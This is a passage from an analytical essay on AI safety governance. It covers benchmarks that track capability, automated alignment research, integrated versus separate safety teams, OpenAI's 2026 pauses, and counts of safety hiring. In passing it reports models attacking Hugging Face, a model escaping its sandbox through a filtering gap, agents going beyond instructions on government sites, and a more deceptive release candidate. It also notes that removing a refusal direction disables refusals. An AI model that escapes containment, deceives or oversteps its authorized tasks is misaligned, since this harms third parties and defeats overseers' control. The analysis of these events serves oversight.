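| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, the math sections of two American college entrance exams, the SAT and ACT, have a correlation of 81.5 percent. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40 percent as low and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks also rose with the amount of computation used to train a model, so a developer could raise its safety scores by training a bigger model.

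Whether a model appears better calibrated can depend heavily on the measure a company uses. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. The Brier score, a common measure, had a 95.5 percent correlation with the models' accuracy, while root mean squared calibration error had only a 20.1 percent correlation. The Brier score adds calibration error to a term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so a company using it could report better calibration when its model had only learned more facts.

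Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who creates a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability and try to design it to keep that correlation low. They also want developers to claim better safety only when safety has improved relative to capability. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, which summarizes the study, adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) advise readers to "Focus on safety problems that aren't solved with scale."

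Safetywashing can happen without bad faith. Ren and colleagues describe three ways it happens: companies want to look responsible, researchers want grants, and people assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research. The last is close to what Gieryn studied, because people label the work according to the group that produced it.

### What a high correlation leaves open

The study is better evidence about benchmarks than about the research fields they represent. MT-Bench uses a language model to grade conversational answers by standards meant to match people's preferences. The high correlation between its scores and model capability shows that more capable models give answers people like. It doesn't show that these models would follow their developers' intentions when nobody can check the result, the problem OpenAI's Superalignment team was studying.

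The result for oversight is weaker still. GPQA is a set of very hard science questions, so capable models should do well on it. Its creators hoped researchers would use it to test whether people can get reliable answers from a system that knows more than they do. The useful result of such an experiment is how much the supervision helps. Ren and colleagues reply that methods built around these questions often turn into general ways of improving accuracy. That is a fair criticism of some of the research, but the correlation doesn't show it.

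A technique could also make a particular model safer even if scores correlate with capabilities across models. Researchers can test this by comparing the same model before and after applying the technique. Ren and colleagues accept this but think researchers rarely keep doing it once a benchmark becomes popular. A correlation doesn't measure how much scores change, either. In a comment on the summary, nostalgebraist asked what the paper meant by "slope", which it used alongside correlation without defining. If every model scores between 50 and 52, safety research could still raise scores much more than scale does, even if the correlation is perfect.

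*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and confirmed that accuracy on BBQ, a bias test, tracks reasoning tests more closely than it tracks other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model, so a customer who uses it to choose a fair hiring tool might be judging the model's reasoning instead. The paper also found that safety benchmarks with the same label often rank models quite differently. The third test compares a measure of safety with capability, so its result may depend on which safety benchmark someone chooses.

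Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied benchmarks for AI agents, including one in which a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The headline score on this benchmark correlated at 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge test. The share of harmless records that a model recognized as harmless correlated at 0.85 with the same test when they had tested nine models, but at only 0.16 with twenty. Ren and colleagues' sample of 26 was not much larger, so some of their numbers might also change with a different selection of models.

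More capable agents may even be less safe. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists several benchmarks whose creators found that more capable models were easier to attack or more likely to misbehave. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that capability and safety in agents are only partially correlated, and that safety training reduced vulnerability more than scaling alone would predict. Both findings are reasons to measure the overlap between capability and safety again for each new kind of system instead of relying on a list from 2024.

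### Interpretability and automated repairs

Interpretability is hard to classify by the third test because it has no well-established benchmark, which is why Ren and colleagues left it out. Its findings can help developers debug a model that gives dangerous or merely annoying answers. For example, researchers found that a model's refusals depend largely on a single direction in its internal activity, roughly a pattern that is stronger when the model refuses. Developers can edit that direction to make a model refuse harmful requests more reliably, but someone with the model's weights can also remove it so that the model stops refusing.

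*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an Anthropic study in which AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 used this kind of editing to repair small open models. The researchers chose ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure, including sycophancy, deception, hallucination, social bias and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them, training for about 30 minutes on one chip per attempt.

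The study scored each method by the share of the possible improvement it achieved, so raising a model's score from 60 to 80 out of 100 counted as half. The overall score was a geometric mean across several benchmarks, so a method got zero if it failed to improve the model's score on just one of them. For all ten failures, the best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

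Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favored the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing results and the researchers could not.

This comes closer to the third test than most safety research does. The agents worked on a fixed model, and the study rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following. But a method that made the model both safer and much more capable would have passed, so the rule guards against damaging the product more than against safetywashing. The rule also treats instruction following as a capability to preserve, although OpenAI's Alignment team had treated it as the goal of alignment in 2022.

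The agents' skill at research is also a capability. If Anthropic replaced the sycophancy benchmarks with tests of mathematics, much the same setup would automate capabilities research. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks the ability to speed up AI research as a danger in itself.

The study's success may also be weak evidence about the harder parts of alignment. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that important alignment tasks are fuzzy and hard to supervise, so automated research could contain errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such tasks. The failures they chose, such as inventing facts and leaking private information, are also ones that a company would want to fix for its customers.

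### The case for useful safety research

Safety research can benefit from overlapping with product work. Ouyang and colleagues use the term "alignment tax" for the performance a model loses when developers align it, and warn that companies might not adopt a technique with a high tax. Their first version of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard language tests, but they recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training data into the reinforcement learning. A safety method has to be used to prevent harm, and if customers want it, it also gets tested on real requests and funded by revenue. Superalignment worked on a problem that customers did not yet have, and it reportedly never received most of the compute it was promised.

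This is a good reason to do such work, but a weaker reason to count it as a company's contribution to safety. If customers would have paid for the work anyway, the company has given up nothing for safety by funding it. The stronger the commercial case for a project, the less we can learn from it about how the company treats research that has none. A company could address this by separately reporting the safety research it doesn't expect to improve its products.

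Customers are also an unreliable guide to which fixes matter. They wanted a chatbot that followed instructions, which RLHF gave them, but users who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o update before its launch liked that as well.

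## Separate safety teams or safety staff inside research

A company may see little reason to separate safety researchers from the people who build its models if much safety research also improves the product. OpenAI merged the two groups in July 2026. In March 2026, Anthropic moved some of its researchers into a unit meant to inform the public, and Elon Musk said that safety was everyone's job at his company xAI. These arrangements differ in how much safety staff know about a model during its development and how much power they have to stop it.

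### The argument for integration

The argument for putting safety staff inside research has three premises:

1. Developers make the decisions that matter most for a model's safety during training.
2. People outside the research organization learn of those decisions late.
3. People who learn late can do little except accept or reject a finished model.

Supporters conclude that safety staff should belong to research, where they can influence a model while it is still easy to change.

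OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o supports the first premise, because the fault came largely from a reward signal that developers had added during training. But companies also make important decisions after training, such as which customers get access and whether to publish the weights. And executives, not the researchers on a training run, decide how soon the next model has to be ready.

The second premise is true of many companies, but they could change it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that page OpenAI's safety, security and research teams together when a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. The safety team would get that alert wherever it was in the organization. Still, monitors only report what someone built them to detect, and researchers learn a lot from talking to each other. The Google staff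 who were about to move to global affairs worried about losing that contact.

As for the third premise, the power to reject a finished model is considerable but hard to use, because the company has already put months and a great deal of computing power into the model. Someone who objects to a reward signal in the first week is asking the company to discard much less work. Early involvement should therefore prevent some confrontations, provided that the research manager listens, which the three premises do not guarantee.

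### The argument for separation

Supporters of separate teams start from incentives:

1. The people who build and release models bear the cost of delay.
2. People who bear that cost tend to take warnings too lightly.
3. Reporting lines affect which warnings reach someone who can stop a release.

Some conclude that safety staff need a boss and a budget outside research, and the power to halt work without a research manager's consent.

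Accidents harm developers too. OpenAI lost weeks of training after its models attacked Hugging Face. But a delay is certain and immediate, whereas an accident may never happen, and part of the harm falls on others, as it did on Hugging Face. The first premise is therefore right about the lopsided incentives, though developers have some reason to be careful.

The second premise is plausible, but separate safety staff could have the opposite bias. They will get the blame for an accident but no credit for launching on time, so they may always want one more test. This is a reason to let someone else settle some disputes, or at least to make safety staff explain what evidence would satisfy them.

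The third premise relies heavily on the organization chart. Staff can also take a warning to the board or to a journalist, though at some risk to their careers. And a separate team can be powerless. A co-founder helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team, and the company publicly promised it computing power, yet managers reportedly refused its requests. All the teams in a company ultimately answer to the same chief executive, so they can be only partly separate.

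### What investigators recommended after the Columbia accident

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart during re-entry on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit the left wing about 82 seconds after launch, and the damage let in hot gas as the shuttle returned. NASA engineers had seen the strike on film and wanted images of the wing in orbit, but mission managers did not pursue their requests. Foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to see these strikes as a maintenance problem.

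The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's August 2003 report found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. These engineers were fully integrated into the shuttle program. They learned of the foam strike early in the flight and understood what it could mean, but they could not get a photograph taken.

NASA also had safety staff, including a headquarters office set up after the 1986 Challenger accident. But the shuttle program paid for much of the shuttle's safety work, so it could influence the amount of that work. Safety representatives attended the mission's meetings and raised few objections. The managers were under pressure to deliver a section of the International Space Station by February 2004.

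The board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body that could grant exceptions to them. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and check for itself that the shuttle was ready to launch. It would get its funding directly from NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

This remedy combines parts of both arguments. An engineer can work beside the program's staff every day and still answer to someone outside the program when its managers request an exception. The shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing a crew, but NASA changed so much after the accident that nobody can attribute this to the new authority alone.

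AI companies would have trouble setting up an independent authority over exceptions, because it would need exact requirements. NASA's original specifications did not allow foam to hit the shuttle at all, so somebody could have asked who had approved the exception. No comparable specification exists for how honest a model must be. When OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs, it warned that the "emergent complexity" of each new generation of models makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power. An independent authority at an AI company would first need researchers to write many of its requirements.

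### OpenAI's merger in July 2026

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems since 2024, told staff in July 2026 that he was leaving (Maxwell Zeff, Wired). His departure followed a reorganization that put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems and reported to Glaese.

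Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave two reasons. In a memo to staff, he wrote that the company was training models at "a much faster cadence" and releasing them sooner, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He also told Wired that safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

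The second reason is the integration argument. The first is more awkward. If models arrive too quickly for the safety teams to keep up, a company can coordinate better or slow down. Chen's memo proposed better coordination, which may have been enough. But under the new structure, a safety manager who thought OpenAI should slow down would have to persuade the executives in charge of research.

According to The Next Web, critics argued that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. The blogger aidatumpoint, in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, objected that the safety teams report to Glaese, who reports to Chen. This is a fair description of the structure, but Glaese came from alignment research, so she may take warnings more seriously than a manager with a purely commercial background.

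The merger may also have changed less than news coverage suggested. According to The Next Web, it was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research lead. *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a post on the blog Intelligibberish, reports that Altman told staff a few months before the merger that he would stop directly overseeing the safety and security teams. If that is right, safety staff had already lost their most direct route to the chief executive.

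Several other people with safety or ethics roles left that summer. Axios listed Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had stayed less than a year. People leave for many reasons, and some had probably decided to go before the merger, so the number of departures doesn't show what staff thought of it. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* offers a generous explanation, that the industry is immature and the places where it needs safety staff keep changing. A harsher one is that OpenAI was cutting back safety procedures to release products faster, but the article acknowledges that there is no direct evidence for this.

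### Anthropic's institute and xAI's shared responsibility

The Anthropic Institute combines the Frontier Red Team with the Societal Impacts and Economic Research teams and began with about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. Its leader, Jack Clark, took the title "Head of Public Benefit".

The grouping makes most sense if the three teams mainly produce information. The early hires Anthropic announced fit that purpose. Matt Botvinick was hired to lead work on AI and the rule of law, and Anton Korinek to study how AI could transform economic activity. The institute excludes Anthropic's alignment and interpretability teams, whose findings can directly change how the company trains a model.

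This could give the red team more freedom to publish unwelcome results and less involvement in launches. A test of whether Claude helps someone make a pathogen can both inform a government and delay a release, but the announcement covers only the first use. Anthropic did keep some links to development. It hired the economist Zoë Hitzig to connect the economics work to model training, and said the institute's findings will inform how the whole company acts.

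Anthropic has both separate safety teams and safety staff inside research. Its alignment researchers work inside research, and one team, Alignment Stress-Testing, is meant to look for flaws in the company's own safety reports. Anthropic's institute is further from training, but a co-founder heads it and it has a public audience.

xAI's approach was much looser. In February 2026 The Verge quoted a former employee who said, "Safety is a dead org at xAI." Another former employee said that Musk wanted the company's chatbot, Grok, to be more "unhinged" because he associated safety with censorship. Both were anonymous and had already left. Musk answered criticism of xAI's lack of a safety team on X by writing that safety was everyone's job, and he dismissed the alternative as a powerless department meant to reassure outsiders. He added that Tesla and SpaceX made very safe products without such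 a team.

Musk has a point about powerless departments. They fit Meyer and Rowan's account of organizations, and the Superalignment team came close to being one. But making everyone responsible for safety doesn't settle who can stop a launch when colleagues disagree. Musk's examples, Tesla and SpaceX, are also subject to outside authorities. US regulators can make Tesla recall a car. NASA had to certify SpaceX's capsule before NASA astronauts could fly in it regularly, while no regulator had to certify Grok before its release.

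### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

OpenAI disclosed several interruptions to its work in the months around the merger, so the company is the best available test case for whether a developer with integrated safety staff will stop work.

| Date | What OpenAI stopped | What prompted it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed July 20 | Internal access to a model trained for long tasks | Failures during use that existing tests had missed | Limited access, with new tests and monitoring |
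| Disclosed August 18 | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The attack on Hugging Face, and early signs that Astra had critical hacking ability | The largest planned run stayed on hold |
| September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | A research model's escape from its restricted environment | Frontier training without live internet access |
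| Reported September 28 | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | The release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

In August, OpenAI wrote that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many of its training and evaluation jobs were still paused. When the monitors raise a top-priority alert, OpenAI gives its safety, security and research teams 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

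That instruction puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, as the Columbia board wanted. But it applies only to what the monitors can detect. Part of the evidence is the model's written chain of thought, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real goals.

Staff also need a way to carry out a decision to stop a model. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the model that escaped on September 20 had found a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups, and OpenAI's kill switch failed. In November, OpenAI said a central system could now halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

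The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence for integration because staff found the problem in tests before any customer had the model. The other three stops followed failures, although signs from Astra also contributed to the August one. Jain said the model fell short of the company's standards for alignment, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks. *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), from the newsletter Moveable Feed, treats the episode as a test of governance and one of the clearest examples of a company slowing down because it couldn't trust a model's behavior.

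This case shows that a company with integrated safety staff can cancel a release. It is less clear whether the staff could have canceled it themselves, since OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. If Jain recommended against the release and the leaders agreed, the case doesn't show what would have happened if they had disagreed.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in the same week that Heidecke's departure became known. Zeff reported that, by OpenAI's own account, the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behavior compared with its predecessors. Less than three months later, OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra over alignment. Safety staff worked under a research executive on both occasions, so the reporting line can't explain why OpenAI released one model and canceled the other. The second model may have behaved much worse.

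The events of that summer probably explain more. By late September, OpenAI had dealt with the Hugging Face attack and an escape from a training environment. It was also reviewing incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The company was preparing to go public while 42 state attorneys general investigated it. Releasing a deceptive model then would have been bad for business as well as unsafe. A model with a serious flaw that customers and investors were unlikely to notice would be a harder test of the safety staff's authority.

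### David Robinson's objection

On October 3, two days after the September pause ended, The Atlantic published an essay by David Robinson, who had just left OpenAI. He had led transparency work on its safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), and had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

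Robinson criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, looks for problems and strengthens the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as systems became more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He thought the company's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He wanted the "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" that people expect at a nuclear plant (Jackson Chen, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, Engadget, 2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

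Three of the four stops fit his description, since OpenAI acted after something had gone wrong. The company drew nearly the opposite lesson from one of them. It wrote in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that the failures of its long-running model had reinforced the value of iterative deployment, because limited use revealed problems that its tests had missed. Both views can be right, since learning from small failures works well while the failures stay small, and Robinson worries that they will grow.

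The nuclear comparison has limits. Engineers understand a reactor's physics far better than anyone understands a large model, so they can plan for most failures in advance. The nuclear industry also learned a lot from accidents. But a poor understanding of models does not justify taking fewer precautions. A nuclear operator also needs a regulator's license before it starts a reactor.

If the culture is the problem, as his complaint suggests, moving the safety staff out of research might achieve little, because the new department would face the same launch dates. An independent authority would help only if it could change those dates.

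### Who can delay a launch, and how often they have

In September 2024, OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent board committee with formal authority to delay launches, according to Peters in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. OpenAI didn't mention the committee when it explained the August pause. The committee's members may have approved the pause, or the executives may have acted before the committee did.

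To judge any of these companies, an outsider would need to know:

- who can stop a training run or a launch without permission from someone responsible for the schedule;
- how often safety staff have asked for a delay, and how often leaders have refused;
- who sets the budget and pay of the people who ask;
- whether anyone has to tell the board about a refusal.

The number of delays is hard to interpret without the number of requests. Suppose two companies each release ten models in a year. Safety staff at the first ask for a delay four times and get it three times, while those at the second never ask. Staff at the second company may not ask because its models are safer, because they fixed the problems during training, as supporters of integration would hope, or because they have learned that asking is useless.

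The same uncertainty affects comparisons between companies. In August, Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). An absence of pauses at Anthropic would support that claim only if someone there had been willing and able to call one.

Outsiders are unlikely to find out who ordered a pause when even its date is unclear. OpenAI says its second training pause began on September 20, the day of the escape. But the Associated Press, in a story carried by KQED, reported that the company decided to halt development on September 25, hours after it disclosed the incidents on government websites.

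OpenAI could now answer some of these questions without revealing much about its models. By November it required one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It could publish how many models failed each review and whether anyone overruled the reviewers, and outsiders could check the figures. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published that month, lists four organizations that would evaluate its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from the inside: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols cover discussions with employees, so the assessors could ask safety staff when they last tried to delay a launch.

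## What job postings and headcounts can show

Outsiders can rarely ask a company's safety staff about their work, but they can read its job postings and try to count the staff. Critics cite these counts as a measure of how seriously the company takes safety, though the counts depend heavily on which jobs the person counting considers safety work.

A job posting is good evidence of which role a company wanted to fill at a certain time and how it described that role, but poor evidence of who already works there. A team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet, as Denain and Hutcheson (2026) point out in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. One posting can also lead to ten hires or none.

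Job postings may not show how many people a company has hired or wants to hire. Anthropic first published *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025) in October 2025 and was still updating it ten months later. The company may have hired many people through that one posting, or it may have struggled to find anyone. A copy of OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness*, which offered a salary of $555,000, later carried a notice that the job was closed to applications. OpenAI may have hired someone or given up looking. Anthropic's list of openings in April 2026, *Join our team*, includes a French-speaking account executive once for London and once for Dublin. These could be two jobs, or one job that could be based in either city.

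### More openings in sales than in research

Denain and Hutcheson collected job openings at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. Sales-related roles made up 31 percent of Anthropic's openings, up from 17 percent a year earlier, and 28 percent of OpenAI's, up from 18 percent. Research roles made up 12 percent at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. The growth in sales roles was concentrated in technical jobs, such as engineers who help customers use the models.

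These percentages don't show that either company cut its research hiring. If a company goes from 10 research openings out of 100 to 20 out of 400, the number of research openings has doubled, but their share has fallen from 10 to 5 percent. The numbers can also be so small that opening or closing a handful of research jobs visibly changes the percentage. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3 percent of its list, which implies about 700 openings in total and only about 50 in research.

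The published breakdown has no separate share for safety, and adding one would be hard. An alignment researcher would probably be counted under research, a specialist in weapons policy under policy, and a programmer who builds misuse monitoring under engineering. Someone would have to read every posting and decide which jobs are safety jobs, and the field disagrees about what counts as safety.

The newsletter post *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* sorts 708 openings at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by category. Its author used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to do the sorting and questioned most of the results. The "Safety/Security" category combines AI safety, trust and safety, and security engineering, while alignment and interpretability fall under "Research". The safety count therefore includes engineers who protect the company's network but not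 researchers who study how to supervise systems smarter than people.

The author found the most safety openings at Anthropic and described OpenAI's safety hiring as "traditional security, not AI safety". The post presents this as evidence that OpenAI had turned away from safety, and cites the end of its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams. The inference is weak because a fully staffed team doesn't need to advertise. The author mentions full staffing as a possible reason why OpenAI had only seven research postings, and it could equally explain a lack of alignment postings. OpenAI has also advertised for senior safety staff at other times. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December 2025 that the company wanted a head of preparedness to develop threat models, test models' capabilities and set risk thresholds.

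The post puts sales at about 40 percent of openings at both Anthropic and OpenAI, roughly ten percentage points above Denain and Hutcheson's figures. The two counts come from different dates and may use different definitions of sales. If careful counts can differ this much for sales jobs, which are fairly easy to recognize, they could differ much more for safety jobs.

### A job board where someone has already chosen

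The 80,000 Hours job board avoids some of this sorting because staff at the career-advice organization pick the postings by hand. Between March 2023 and March 2026, the board carried 3,654 postings on AI safety and security, each tagged with one or more skills. Six AI companies accounted for 645 of them: Anthropic (253), OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek.

Among the AI company postings, 49 percent were tagged information security, 39 percent software engineering and 37 percent research. Among the university postings, 86 percent were tagged research. Many of the company jobs on the board therefore involve protecting systems and building software. But the board treats safety and security as one field, which partly explains the high figure for security.

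The 80,000 Hours job board, whose listings are picked by hand, leaves out jobs that companies fill privately, probably including many senior ones. It may also include jobs that have little to do with safety. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* describes its author's complaint to 80,000 Hours that some of the listed jobs at AI companies looked like lobbying or engineering support. The board also can't show what share of a company's hiring goes to safety, because it leaves out most sales and product jobs.

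AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counts every opening in employers' own hiring systems instead of hand-picking jobs. It found 69 openings at eight organizations devoted to AI safety on June 17, 2026. This method works when an organization's whole purpose is safety. The paper lists Anthropic's openings separately because most of them aren't safety work, so finding Anthropic's safety share would still require sorting its jobs one by one.

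### Four advertisements read closely

Individual advertisements show why sorting jobs by department or title produces errors. OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* and *Data Scientist, Preparedness* are jobs on the same team. Anthropic has advertised for both a machine learning or research engineer and a *Privacy Research Engineer, Safeguards* in its Safeguards organization.

| Job | Department | Main duties | Does the company call it research? |
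|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modeler, OpenAI | Safety Systems | Working out how models could cause severe harm, and forecasting it | The team, yes |
| Data scientist, OpenAI | Data Science | Measuring how well safeguards prevent extreme harm | No |
| ML/research engineer, Anthropic | AI Research & Engineering | Detecting misuse and protecting users' well-being | Partly |
| Privacy research engineer, Anthropic | Safeguards (Trust & Safety) | Auditing models' use of private data and developing training methods that protect it | Yes |

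OpenAI's threat modeler would describe how a model might lead to a biological attack, a cyberattack or a loss of human control, then work with the company's biology and cybersecurity leads to estimate how much risk remains after the planned safeguards. OpenAI calls Preparedness "a critical Safety Research team", but the threat modeler's job is closer to intelligence analysis than to laboratory work. The data scientist would study the errors of OpenAI's classifiers, both the harmful requests they miss and the harmless ones they block, and would help monitor models for sabotage. This work requires statistics and experimental design, so it is research by most ordinary standards, but OpenAI lists the role under Data Science and doesn't call it research.

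OpenAI seems to have categorized the data scientist job by profession and the threat modeler job by purpose. Counting jobs in Safety Systems would miss the data scientist job, while searching for "Preparedness" would find both. Searching for "researcher" would miss both but find OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, a job on the same team that also concerns safeguards.

At Anthropic, the engineer would build classifiers, look for attacks spread over several exchanges, research automated red teaming, and defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. The role covers user well-being as well as misuse, so one person could work on both the pathogen case and the case of a user in a mental health crisis. Under the narrow definition, only part of that person's time would count as safety research.

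Most companies would class the privacy job as responsible AI. Anthropic advertised for "researchers" but listed the job under trust and safety. On the April 2026 list, the same title appears among the research engineering jobs, so Anthropic apparently filed the role under different departments at different times. A count by department would have shown a change in research hiring even if the duties stayed the same.

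Searching for a team's name only partly solves the problem. At least 18 titles on that list contain the word "Safeguards". Five are research engineering jobs, twelve are in policy, enforcement and threat investigation, and one is in program management. The search misses jobs listed beside them that clearly concern catastrophic risk, including a policy manager for chemical weapons and a research scientist for biological safety. Names can also mislead people who read the advertisement itself, as when some press accounts connected OpenAI's advertisement for an alignment researcher with the Mission Alignment team.

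For some jobs, even the full description doesn't settle whether the work is safety research. OpenAI's listing for *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* describes a team that aims to build "safer, more capable base models", meaning models that have finished the main stage of training but that developers haven't yet tuned for users. The team also designs tests to catch unsafe behavior during training. Ren and colleagues would compare the team's gains in safety and capability, but nobody can do that yet because the company is still hiring. The title "Research Engineer, Cybersecurity Reinforcement Learning" at Anthropic is just as ambiguous, since someone could train a model to find security holes for defenders, attackers or both.

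None of the four advertisements names the manager. An applicant can learn which department the job is in, but not whether the person who sets the job's priorities also has to meet a launch date. That is the most important missing detail for the dispute over separate and integrated safety teams.

### One list of openings and three safety shares

Suppose a company advertises 500 jobs, and three people calculate its safety share:

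- Under the narrow definition, only research and testing aimed at preventing catastrophe counts.
- Under the middle definition, research on everyday harms and the enforcement of usage rules count too.
- Under the broad definition, information security and training models to follow instructions also count.

| Kind of job | Openings | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
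| Research testing for dangerous capabilities | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Research on misuse, bias and user well-being | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Usage policy and enforcement | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Information security | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Research on training models to follow instructions | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Other research | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sales, product, finance and the rest | 395 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **500** | **18** | **50** | **85** |

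The narrow share is 3.6 percent (18 of 500), the middle share is 10 percent (50 of 500), and the broad share is 17 percent (85 of 500). The broad share is almost five times the narrow one, although all three people read the same list and made no mistakes.

The categories in the newsletter post would give a different total of 63 jobs, or 12.6 percent, none of them in alignment research. That total would consist of the 6 testing jobs, the 12 on misuse, bias and well-being, the 20 in policy and enforcement, and the 25 in information security.

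The choice of denominator matters even more. The list has 60 research openings (12 + 6 + 12 + 10 + 20), which is 12 percent of the total, the same as Anthropic's share in March 2026. Even under the narrow definition, 18 of those 60 are safety jobs. The company could truthfully say that safety makes up 30 percent of its research openings, and a critic could say just as truthfully that it makes up 3.6 percent of all openings. If the company then advertised another 100 sales jobs, the critic's figure would fall to 3 percent without any change in the company's safety research.

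### Counting the people

Headcounts are closer than job postings to what people want to know, because they count staff rather than vacancies. But companies seldom publish them, so outsiders have to estimate. Google, for example, gave no figures when Tech Brew asked about its AI ethics staff.

The best-known recent estimate is by the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026) that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. She called her figures "a rough estimate" and compared investment in safety roles to a rounding error next to spending on making models more powerful.

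Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an unsigned summary, gives a columnist's count of roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4 percent. According to Mentat, the column doesn't include her counting method or a definition of "safety". Without that information, nobody can repeat the estimate or tell whether it includes the people who build misuse classifiers.

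Mentat also cites reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If those figures are part of the same count, that leaves about 170 people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. Google's AI responsibility team alone had roughly 90 members that year. Either Olson counted fairly narrowly or she missed some people.

Others repeated her comparison in a stronger form. The title of Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) applies an estimate for four companies to the whole field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* had already counted 604 full-time technical staff at AI safety organizations, including nonprofits and university groups, which is more people than most passenger planes can hold.

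The same analysis counts only 15 people at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. The figure of 200 for OpenAI is about 13 times as high, which a year's hiring is unlikely to explain. The lower count covers teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and its author estimated their size partly from companies' published research. It leaves out people who split their time between safety and other work, and most people in trust and safety, who publish little. The author acknowledged the numbers for some companies might be too low.

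Both estimates measure staffing but not other resources, such as computing power, which was the main shortage for OpenAI's Superalignment team. Headcounts will also become less informative as AI agents do more of the research, as they did in Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated repairs.

### When a team disappears and its members stay

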